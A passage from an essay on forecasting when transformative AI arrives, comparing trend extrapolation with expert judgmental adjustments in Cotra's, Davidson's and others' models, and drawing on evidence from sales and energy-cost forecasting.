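Here v̄ is the experts' average correlation with the truth and r̄ is their average correlation with each other. If two AI analysts each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with each other, their combined forecast has a correlation of 0.63 with the truth. Replacing one of them with an electricity planner who has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.3 with the remaining analyst raises the result to 0.68. A forecaster who already has a trend line and one expert on AI hardware would probably gain more from adding someone who builds power stations than from adding another expert who relies on the same charts.

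## How much do these adjustments change the forecast date?

A forecaster who adjusts a growth rate needs to know how many years the adjustment is worth. A gap of G OOM closes in t = G/r years if effective compute grows by r OOM a year. Multiplying the rate by 1 + ε gives

$$t' = \frac{G}{r(1+\varepsilon)} = \frac{t}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{dt}{dr} = -\frac{G}{r^2}$$

A growth rate set 10% too low makes the forecast wait 11% too long, no matter how far away the target is. The same error adds more years when the target is distant or growth is slow.

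According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a successor to her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Alexander puts the distance their models had to cover at twelve orders of magnitude (OOM). Covering that distance takes about 22 years at 3.6x a year (0.56 OOM) and about 12 years at 10.7x (1.03 OOM). An error in a level changes the date less here, since a compute requirement ten times too high delays the forecast by 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster one.

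Uncertainty about the growth rate gives the forecast date a long late tail. If growth is 0.56 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.15, the median wait for 12 OOM is 22 years and the 90% range is 15 to 39 years. Forecasters should report the median rather than the average, because a few draws with growth close to zero produce very long waits that can dominate the average.

### The running example in years

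Suppose the target is 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute away and algorithms improve 3x (0.48 OOM) a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach the target under several of the methods for combining the trend with the invented expert's judgment.

| Growth of training compute, OOM a year | Median wait, years | 90% range, years |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend, raw error: 0.62 ± 0.041 | 5.5 | 5.1–5.8 |
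| Fitted trend, widened: 0.62 ± 0.15 | 5.5 | 4.5–7.0 |
| Linear pool | 6.2 | 4.7–8.0 |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.3 | 5.3–8.0 |
| Bayes' rule: 0.47 ± 0.083 | 6.3 | 5.5–7.4 |
| Expert alone: 0.40 ± 0.10 | 6.8 | 5.7–8.4 |

Replacing the fitted trend entirely with the expert's estimate moves the median forecast date by only 1.4 years. Her growth rate for training compute is 35% below the fitted one, but training compute accounts for just over half of the growth in effective compute, so total growth falls by 20%. The choice of method affects the range more than the median. The range is 0.7 years wide with the raw error and 3.3 years wide with the linear pool.

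The rate of algorithmic progress affects the forecast date more than any choice in the table. With the fitted compute trend, the wait is 8.2 years at Cotra's rate of 1.3x a year and 4.3 years at the 6x that Ho and colleagues estimated. A forecaster's time is therefore better spent estimating algorithmic progress than choosing between pooling rules.

### Other people's inputs in Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 *superforecasters* (people with proven forecasting records) and 89 experts on existential risk. Three of its questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into the model and kept Cotra's distribution for the compute that TAI requires.

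Replacing Cotra's own inputs with the superforecasters' median inputs lowered the chance that enough compute would be available by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. It also moved the median date for TAI from 2050 to about 2090. The chance by 2100 fell less, from 78% to 60%.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (90% range) | Epoch AI's later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025, revised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
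| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6 to 7.5) | 1.7 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by 2024 ($10 million to $70 million) | $61 million in 2023 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years (6.7 to 11.2) | 0.55 years |
| Halving time of compute needed, through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (1.5 to 3.4) | about 0.7 years |

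Two of the superforecasters' medians were already too low by 2023. Hardware delivered six times as much compute per dollar as they expected for 2024, well outside their range, and the largest training run cost more than the $35 million they forecast. Cotra's revised hardware figure for 2025 was also slightly too low by then.

The three growth rates now look too slow as well, although they cover periods that have barely begun. Cotra has been closer on hardware prices and spending, and the superforecasters on algorithms. The largest error is on spending, where doubling $35 million every 8.4 years gives about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 may have been too high, though by a much smaller factor.

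Some of the disagreement came from the tournament's questions. They asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. They also asked about progress in image classification, which she expected to be faster than progress towards a transformative model. But many forecasters just multiplied current spending by a modest factor, and some used data so old that they unknowingly forecast future prices above prices at the time.

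Spending was also the largest cause of the change in the model's output. Cotra's spending forecast starts at $1 billion, doubles every 2.5 years, and reaches about $600 billion by 2050 under her cap of 1% of GDP. That is 2,000 times the superforecasters' $300 million, whereas the two hardware forecasts differ by a factor of only about seven by then.

Hadshar's range is 7% to 32% for the chance by 2050 and about 2065 to after 2100 for the median date. The higher probability and earlier date use the superforecasters' most optimistic values for all three inputs, and the lower probability and later date use their most pessimistic ones. If the errors in the inputs were independent, the chance of three such extremes occurring together would be about one in 8,000, so calling this a 90% range assumes that the errors are correlated.

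The same exercise with experts' inputs gave similar results, except that their most aggressive values raised the chance to 51%. There is little reason to prefer either group. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

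Kokotajlo objected that the exercise left out the most important input, required compute. When he uses a distribution for it that he finds reasonable and keeps Cotra's other inputs, he gets a median of about 2030. But for a forecaster who accepts Cotra's distribution, the other inputs still make a forty-year difference to the forecast date.

The superforecasters would probably have rejected the model. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. That question defined TAI as a rise of more than 15% in world output in one year. For AI that could cheaply replace human labour, they gave 13%. Their doubts about the model as a whole lowered the probability far more than their inputs did.

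A model's own developers can also move the date by years when they revise the model. In August 2023, the default inputs of Epoch AI's timelines model gave a 70% chance of TAI by 2050 and a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. After later revisions, the published version gives an 85% chance by 2050 and a median of 2029.

### Measured inputs in Davidson's model

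Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, forecasts when AI could automate all economic tasks. In the model, AI that can do some research speeds up further AI progress. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100% takes 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that going from 1% to 20% takes 2.

In 2025 John Crox reran the model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which Alexander attributes to him. He raised the growth rates of spending, hardware efficiency and software to match Epoch AI's measurements, for combined growth of about 12x a year. He also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He reasoned that the best AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that Davidson's gap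 of 6 orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation left a little over 5 to go.

| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | 2040 |
| Measured growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The combined effect can be estimated by multiplying the fractions of the wait that remain after each adjustment. Counting from 2022, when the simulation starts, measured growth alone cuts the wait from 18 years to about 13, or 72% of its original length, and the lower requirement alone cuts it to about 10 years, or 56%. Together they should leave 40%, or about 7 years, which is close to the simulated result. Adding the separate savings of 5 and 8 years would give 13 years, but the combined run saves about 11.

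The simple formula exaggerates the effect of faster growth in this model. Starting from a run of GPT-4's size, the formula gives 27 years to reach 10³⁶ FLOP at 2.5x a year (Crox's figure for the original inputs) and 10 years at 12x. The simulation gave 18 and 13 years. Its results are closer together because feedback from AI research shortens slow forecasts, and a 10% limit on the share of the world's computing capacity used for training lengthens fast ones.

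The larger of the two savings comes from the estimate of present automation, which depends on judgment. Crox calls this estimate more debatable than the growth update, which he considers uncontroversial. He supports the estimate with tests in which AI agents matched human researchers working for about four hours, but no test measures the share of research that AI can automate. The exact share matters little, because choosing 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement by only 0.4 OOM, which adds about four months at 12x a year. Davidson's 6 OOM, which is also a judgment, matters more, because each additional OOM adds 11 months.

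For his scenarios, Crox also assumed that growth in training compute would slow from about 4x a year to 3.25x for the 2025 generation of models, 3x in 2027, 2.75x in 2028 and 2.5x in 2030. He reasoned that without a slowdown, data centres for the leading models would cost nearly $1 trillion by about 2030, which companies would be unlikely to spend unless AI seemed very close to full automation. He slowed algorithmic progress too, by half as much. He calls the schedule "hacky", though it roughly matches announced data centre plans. The slowdown has a modest effect, increasing the time needed to cover the remaining distance from 4.9 years to about six, before counting any help from AI in research.

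His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, his aggressive scenario in 2026, and his conservative scenario in 2035. The mean is 2030, later than the central scenario because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

Alexander's summary gives expected growth of 3.6x a year and measured growth of 10.7x, while Crox's post gives about 2.5x and 12x. At the two measured rates, 12 OOM of growth takes nearly the same time, 11.7 and 11.1 years. At the expected rates it takes 22 and 30 years, because an error in a slow rate changes the wait more. The lower expected figure seems to suit Cotra's model better over the long run, since her inputs from 2025 onwards multiply to between 2.1x and 2.5x a year. For Davidson's model, Crox's listed settings for spending and software alone give about 2.4x, so some of the difference may come from leaving out cheaper chips.

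### Were fixed values the problem?

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argued that Cotra's fixed values for compute prices and algorithmic progress probably made her model overconfident. He preferred distributions that change over time.

To see what fixed values leave out, suppose that in a simplified version of the model the gap is 12 orders of magnitude (OOM), with a standard deviation of 4 OOM, and growth is 0.56 OOM a year.

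| Growth rate | Wait under 10 years | Wait over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.56 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.56 ± 0.20 | 7% | 13% |
| Same spread on a log scale | 9% | 8% |

The objection is right, since the fixed rate makes both tails too thin. But most of the missing probability is in the late tail, and Cotra's forecast turned out to be too late. Using distributions would have left slightly more room for very early AGI, as Alexander suggests. The rate of 1.03 that he reports is more than two standard deviations above the centre of the second row. Raising the central estimate of the rate would have improved Cotra's forecast more than widening the distribution around it.

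Hobbhahn's own version of the model also used fixed values, with different central estimates. He had algorithmic efficiency doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years, lowered the compute requirement by 1.5 OOM, gave less weight to the highest biological anchors and expected hardware to improve slightly more slowly. These changes moved the median from 2052 to 2036. For his personal forecast, he added the missing uncertainty by hand and got a median of 2041. By December 2023 he had withdrawn the hardware adjustment, which relied on data for 32-bit arithmetic, and his median was 2030 or earlier.

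Davidson's model can draw its inputs at random instead of fixing them, so that a run gives probabilities as well as a date. A comment on *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites an aggressive run of this kind, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, which put full automation at 2033.7 and the chance of it happening before 2030 at 28%.

### Testing an adjustment

The first test is to remove the judgmental adjustment and rerun the model. Without Cotra's downward adjustment, her algorithmic trend is 0.23 OOM a year instead of 0.09 to 0.15. By the simple formula, 12 OOM would take 26 years instead of 31 to 37, so the adjustment adds 5 to 11 years.

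The full model may give a different result, however. When Hadshar applied a similar adjustment to the superforecasters' algorithmic forecast, lengthening the halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7, the results barely changed. This is probably because Cotra's model caps algorithmic gains, with a ceiling that ranges from 1 to 5 OOM. With a ceiling of 3 OOM, gains run out after 16 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one, well before 2090 in either case.

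The ceiling also complicates Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. If algorithms can improve without limit, raising their rate of progress from 1.3x to 3x a year cuts the wait for 12 OOM from 22 years to 13. With a ceiling of 3 OOM, algorithmic gains stop after six years and the wait is still 20 years, so anyone who raised the rate but kept the ceiling would have wrongly concluded that the rate hardly matters.

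The next test is to vary each input alone, over the whole range that informed people defend. Changing every input by the same 10% ignores that some are far less certain than others. An input may have little effect because its errors cancel. Alexander reports that removing all of Cotra's biological anchors except the most plausible one barely changes her forecast, because the highest and lowest offset each other. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that this cancellation is not reassuring if the method that produced the extreme anchors also produced the middle one.

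Finally, the forecaster should vary the inputs together. Suppose three inputs contribute equally to growth and each is uncertain by 30%. If their errors are independent, the total is uncertain by 17%, and growth one standard deviation slower lengthens a 22-year wait to 26 years. If all three inputs grow 30% slower at once, the wait is 31 years.

Independent errors partly cancel in ordinary back-of-the-envelope estimates too. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* gives a typical error of 4.6x for an estimate with five independent factors, each wrong by about 2x. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the error would be 32x. The post also multiplies several guesses to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States, and gets 6,000 when the true number is about 60,000. The guess for salespeople per dealership was too high, the guess for time per sale was too low,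 and idle hours were left out. All three mistakes made the answer too low.

Alexander points out that Cotra's smaller errors also went in the same direction. A forecaster can look for this in advance by listing how many years each adjustment moves the date, and whether it moves it earlier or later. If nearly all of them make the date later, she should check whether one underlying belief, such as a general reluctance to forecast dramatic change, explains this.

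## Does judgment make trend forecasts more accurate?

If every adjustment in a model delays the forecast date, the forecaster may have found several real obstacles, or she may just dislike dramatic forecasts. Finding out how often such adjustments help requires past adjustments with known outcomes, and AI forecasters have hardly any. Company planners have thousands, because they revise statistical sales forecasts every week or month and soon see the actual sales. Energy researchers have about a decade of expert cost forecasts to compare with actual costs.

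### Four companies, 60,000 sales forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) studied a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, software forecast the next period's sales of every product, and planners then changed some of the forecasts, for example because they knew of a coming promotion. Across more than 60,000 forecasts, these changes increased average accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help most, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

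*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, gives the errors as a percentage of actual sales. The table covers only the forecasts planners changed.

| Change | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, planner | Median error, software | Median error, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
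| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 41% | 29% | 25% | 21% |

At the manufacturers, downward changes to forecasts cut the mean error by 20 percentage points, while upward changes raised it by more than 10. But the median error fell in both cases, so much of the harm from upward changes came from a few very large mistakes. Measuring errors as a percentage of actual sales also exaggerates the contrast, because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount. AI forecasters who measure errors in orders of magnitude avoid this problem.

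Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the manufacturers' average gain at 3.6 points and wrote that it would have exceeded 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes. The figures don't seem comparable. Averaging over all 7,405 changes reproduces the 3.6, but the 20 is the average over the downward changes alone. If the companies had cancelled the upward changes and kept the rest, the average gain over all 7,405 would have been about 9 points.

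The retailer's upward changes look very inaccurate partly because its planners were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out of stock, but calling it a forecast. AI forecasters can easily do the same. Someone who names an early date for transformative AI because governments should be ready by then is giving something like a 10th percentile. If a forecaster averages that date with another person's median, the result is neither a 10th percentile nor a median.

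Large changes probably do better because planners make them only when they have good information. At the manufacturers, 74% of large upward changes moved the forecast in the right direction, compared with 55% of small ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think that many small changes did little more than show that a planner had been involved. Such changes mainly waste time rather than reduce accuracy. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of all changes in held-out test data, accuracy did not generally improve.

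A later review is less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments again did better than upward ones, particularly when they were large. They also found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, which is the usual reason for letting them intervene. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Fildes and Goodwin also led the four-company study, so the review is not a fully independent check on it.

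Economists have done somewhat better. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models of the economy with three models run without adjustment. It then compared adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models. Adjustment improved accuracy more often than not, though with significant exceptions. Macroeconomic models have a few closely linked inputs, so in this respect they resemble AI timeline models more than forecasts for a warehouse of cleaning products do.

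### Half model, half manager

*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested combining forecasts instead of adjusting them. In all five business forecasting situations it studied, combining a simple model with a manager's forecast beat using either one alone. The combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. The paper also assessed a rule of thumb that weights the two equally.

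Averaging two equally accurate forecasts with overlapping errors should produce about this much improvement. If their errors have correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. A gain of 0.09 in R², reported as 16%, implies a rise from about 0.56 to 0.65, so the unexplained share fell by a fifth, from 0.44 to 0.35. The formula gives that reduction when ρ is about 0.6. This rough calculation suggests that managers were worth consulting even though they shared many of the model's mistakes. Equal weights are suitable here because *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) found the models and managers about equally accurate.

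When the person has already seen the model's forecast, averaging it with her own just halves her adjustment. Fildes and colleagues tried this on the manufacturers' held-back data. For forecasts the planners had raised, it lowered the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1%, but for forecasts they had cut, it increased the error from 29.8% to 49.3%, because the planners had been right to cut and had often not cut enough. The invented expert has probably seen Epoch AI's chart, so she is in the planners' position. Moving her 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year halfway back to the fitted 0.62 is right only if people like her typically adjust twice as much as they should.

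Fildes and colleagues also used past errors to estimate the best correction for each company and direction of change. The correction cut the mean error of upward changes from 47.7% to 27.4% at the retailer and from 42.5% to 32.9% at the manufacturers. The manufacturers' result was no better than the 32.3% error from leaving the software's forecast alone. So even a well-estimated correction mostly removed the error that the changes had added, and improved accuracy little beyond that.

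Newer methods try to identify when to give weight to judgment. *When and how to adjust statistical forecasts in supply chains?* (2023) derives a simple rule based on the direction of the proposed change and the accuracy of the statistical forecast, and reports a gain of roughly 3 to 11 percentage points over its baseline. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, an algorithm learned from human judgments how much weight to give them relative to its own predictions, and beat ordinary adjustment in a study that combined a laboratory experiment with field data. These methods need many past forecasts with known outcomes, which do not yet exist for AI inputs.

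### Experts against trend lines in energy

Forecasts of energy technology costs over several years are a closer comparison for AI inputs than sales forecasts, which are made one period ahead. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert forecasts with two kinds of trend. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and under Moore's law, in its general form, it falls by a fixed percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had tested six such laws on past data for 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

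Meng and colleagues made trend forecasts using only the data available in various earlier years, then compared both these and expert forecasts with actual 2019 costs for the six technologies that had both. The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. For 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, although their record would justify wider ones. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports the same overconfidence from retrospective reviews of other expert forecasts.

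For five of the six technologies, both methods' median forecasts for 2019 were above the actual cost, probably because policies and markets were changing the whole energy sector. Averaging forecasts helps when their errors differ, but here most of the error may have been shared. If the trend's forecast is 20% too high and the expert's is 50% too high, every weighted average of the two is at least 20% too high.

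*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the climate research centre CMCC, reports that the coauthors warn against drawing a general conclusion because the comparison covers few technologies, their costs are correlated, and no forecast reached more than ten years ahead. Some expert ranges did contain the outcome.

Experts' errors about individual technologies could be large. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues report in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* that wind power costs fell much faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. Experts surveyed in 2020 therefore expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the earlier survey had predicted. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts that point to a price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour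 for truck batteries in 2050, which battery packs had already reached in 2024.

One possible cause, suggested by a researcher named Gambhir in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, is that experts fear ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. Experts with that fear would forecast a slowdown whether or not there was a reason to expect one.

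Extrapolating a trend also requires judgment. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* combines a 28% fall in battery cost per doubling of production with production growth of 60% a year, and projects a cost of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. At those two rates, cost falls by a fifth each year, so a cost of $100 in 2024 would reach $27 by about 2030 and less than a dollar by 2050. The published figure presumably assumes that production growth slows, which requires a judgment about when.

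Experts can also contribute without forecasting costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much its design must change from site to site. An analyst then uses data on other technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is promising, but the test covered three technologies whose costs were already known.

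### The short record in AI

Extrapolation has one famous success in AI. In the 1995 first edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would pass champion Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider most other early AI forecasts unsuccessful, perhaps because those forecasts had much vaguer targets than a chess rating.

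Recent human forecasts have mostly been too low. In a 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, MATH (mathematics), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Its 2026 survey asked about scores in 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Median forecasts were again low, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* the institute takes recent results as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panel disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%, and a modeller who uses only the median leaves out that view.

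The slow inputs in the 2022 tournament and Cotra's long halving times for algorithms erred in the same direction.

Simple extrapolation also underestimated AI progress for a while. METR's original seven-month doubling time for time horizons soon proved too long, and the record score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also rose faster than a simple trend predicted. The record was 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and 150.3 in early October. A line through those two points gives 154.7 for early March 2026, but the actual record was 158.6, nearly twice the projected gain. Two points give only a crude trend, and a longer history might have produced a better forecast. On these measures, damping the trend would have lowered forecasts that were already too low.

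A long run of forecast revisions in one direction also suggests that people adjust too little each time. If forecasters made full use of what they knew, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys of researchers a year apart, and that prediction markets and compute-based models have also moved earlier. These revisions could instead reflect one surprise, the success of language models, reaching every group at once.

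Not every AI extrapolation has been too low. OpenAI's 2018 doubling time for training compute, 3.4 months, was far too short. Even when extended only from GPT-3, it overestimates GPT-4's compute about fifteenfold. A sceptic who assumed 6.8 months, twice as long, would have come within a factor of about two from the same starting point. Superforecasters aren't uniformly cautious either. The institute reports that they were the group most optimistic about automated forecasting in the 2026 survey, and that their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report differs greatly from that summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, a modeller can't correct superforecasters' forecasts by moving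 them all in one direction.

### When is a change worth making?

Changing a statistical forecast is most clearly justified when the forecaster knows something specific that the past data do not contain. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) reviews research finding that judgment can help with sales promotions, particularly when the statistical model has no term for them. One study it describes gave managers a structured procedure for estimating the effects of events. For two companies, this produced more accurate forecasts than either unaided adjustment or the statistical forecast alone. Without such knowledge, people who extend a line by eye do no better than a formula. Of two studies that used data from the first M-competition, one found judgment as good as statistical methods and the other found it significantly worse.

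Experts also do relatively well when the series is erratic. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that experienced warehouse planners matched the statistical forecast on steady products and beat it on highly variable ones. This is some reason to trust experts more about spending on training runs, which depends on a few companies' decisions, than about chip performance per dollar.

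Habit and incentives do the most harm. Planners in the four-company study were too optimistic about their own promotions, which Fildes and Goodwin blame on the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. AI forecasters should therefore ask what an expert's employer would like to hear, rather than assume that downward changes are better. A company raising money might want to hear forecasts of fast growth, and one worried about regulation might prefer forecasts of slow growth. Planners also paid too much attention to the latest figures, and some companies fitted their software to only six months of data without checking whether older data helped.

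In the sales data, damping the trend by adjusting forecasts against the latest movement made little difference to accuracy. Adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement reduced the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise and 12 after a fall. Fildes and colleagues suspect this was because a promotion or other event had often already begun to affect sales. They measured the trend only as the difference between two periods.

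The two bodies of evidence conflict on the invented expert's cut from 0.62 to 0.40 OOM a year. The cut is large, downward and has a stated cause, like the changes that helped in the sales studies. But it also damps a fast trend, as did the changes that failed for energy costs. Her stated cause, slower growth in chip sales, is already visible in data, so I would give it more weight. However, unlike a sales planner who knows the date of a promotion, she doesn't know when training runs will slow to the pace of chip sales. Her knowledge therefore better supports a scenario with a slowdown at an uncertain date than a lower rate starting today.

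### How far the results carry over

Fildes and colleagues studied forecasts for 1,536 products, and the planners learned each outcome within a week or a month. An AI forecasting model has perhaps five inputs, and a five-year forecast of each can be checked only once, after five years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Errors in the inputs are also correlated. An investment boom would raise spending, chip production and probably algorithmic progress at the same time. The energy comparison has the same problem. If the errors for its six technologies have a correlation of 0.5, the six provide only as much evidence as 1.7 independent technologies.

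The results also depend on the period studied. The energy forecasts ended in 2019, after years of rapid cost reductions, and the AI comparisons come from a boom. In such years, extrapolating the trend worked better than expecting obstacles. By contrast, nuclear power in the United States cost more than forecast for decades. Even a fast trend that has held for years can run into a shortage, as solar did in early 2021, when polysilicon became expensive and solar prices rose.

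AI forecasters could collect better evidence by publishing each forecast with and without the judgmental adjustment, then scoring both. Annual surveys are a start. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and the AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026. But evidence will accumulate slowly. Suppose a forecaster's adjustments beat the unadjusted trend 60% of the time. She would need about 150 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing her record from a coin toss in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. With five inputs scored once a year, that would take 30 years, and longer if the forecast errors are correlated.
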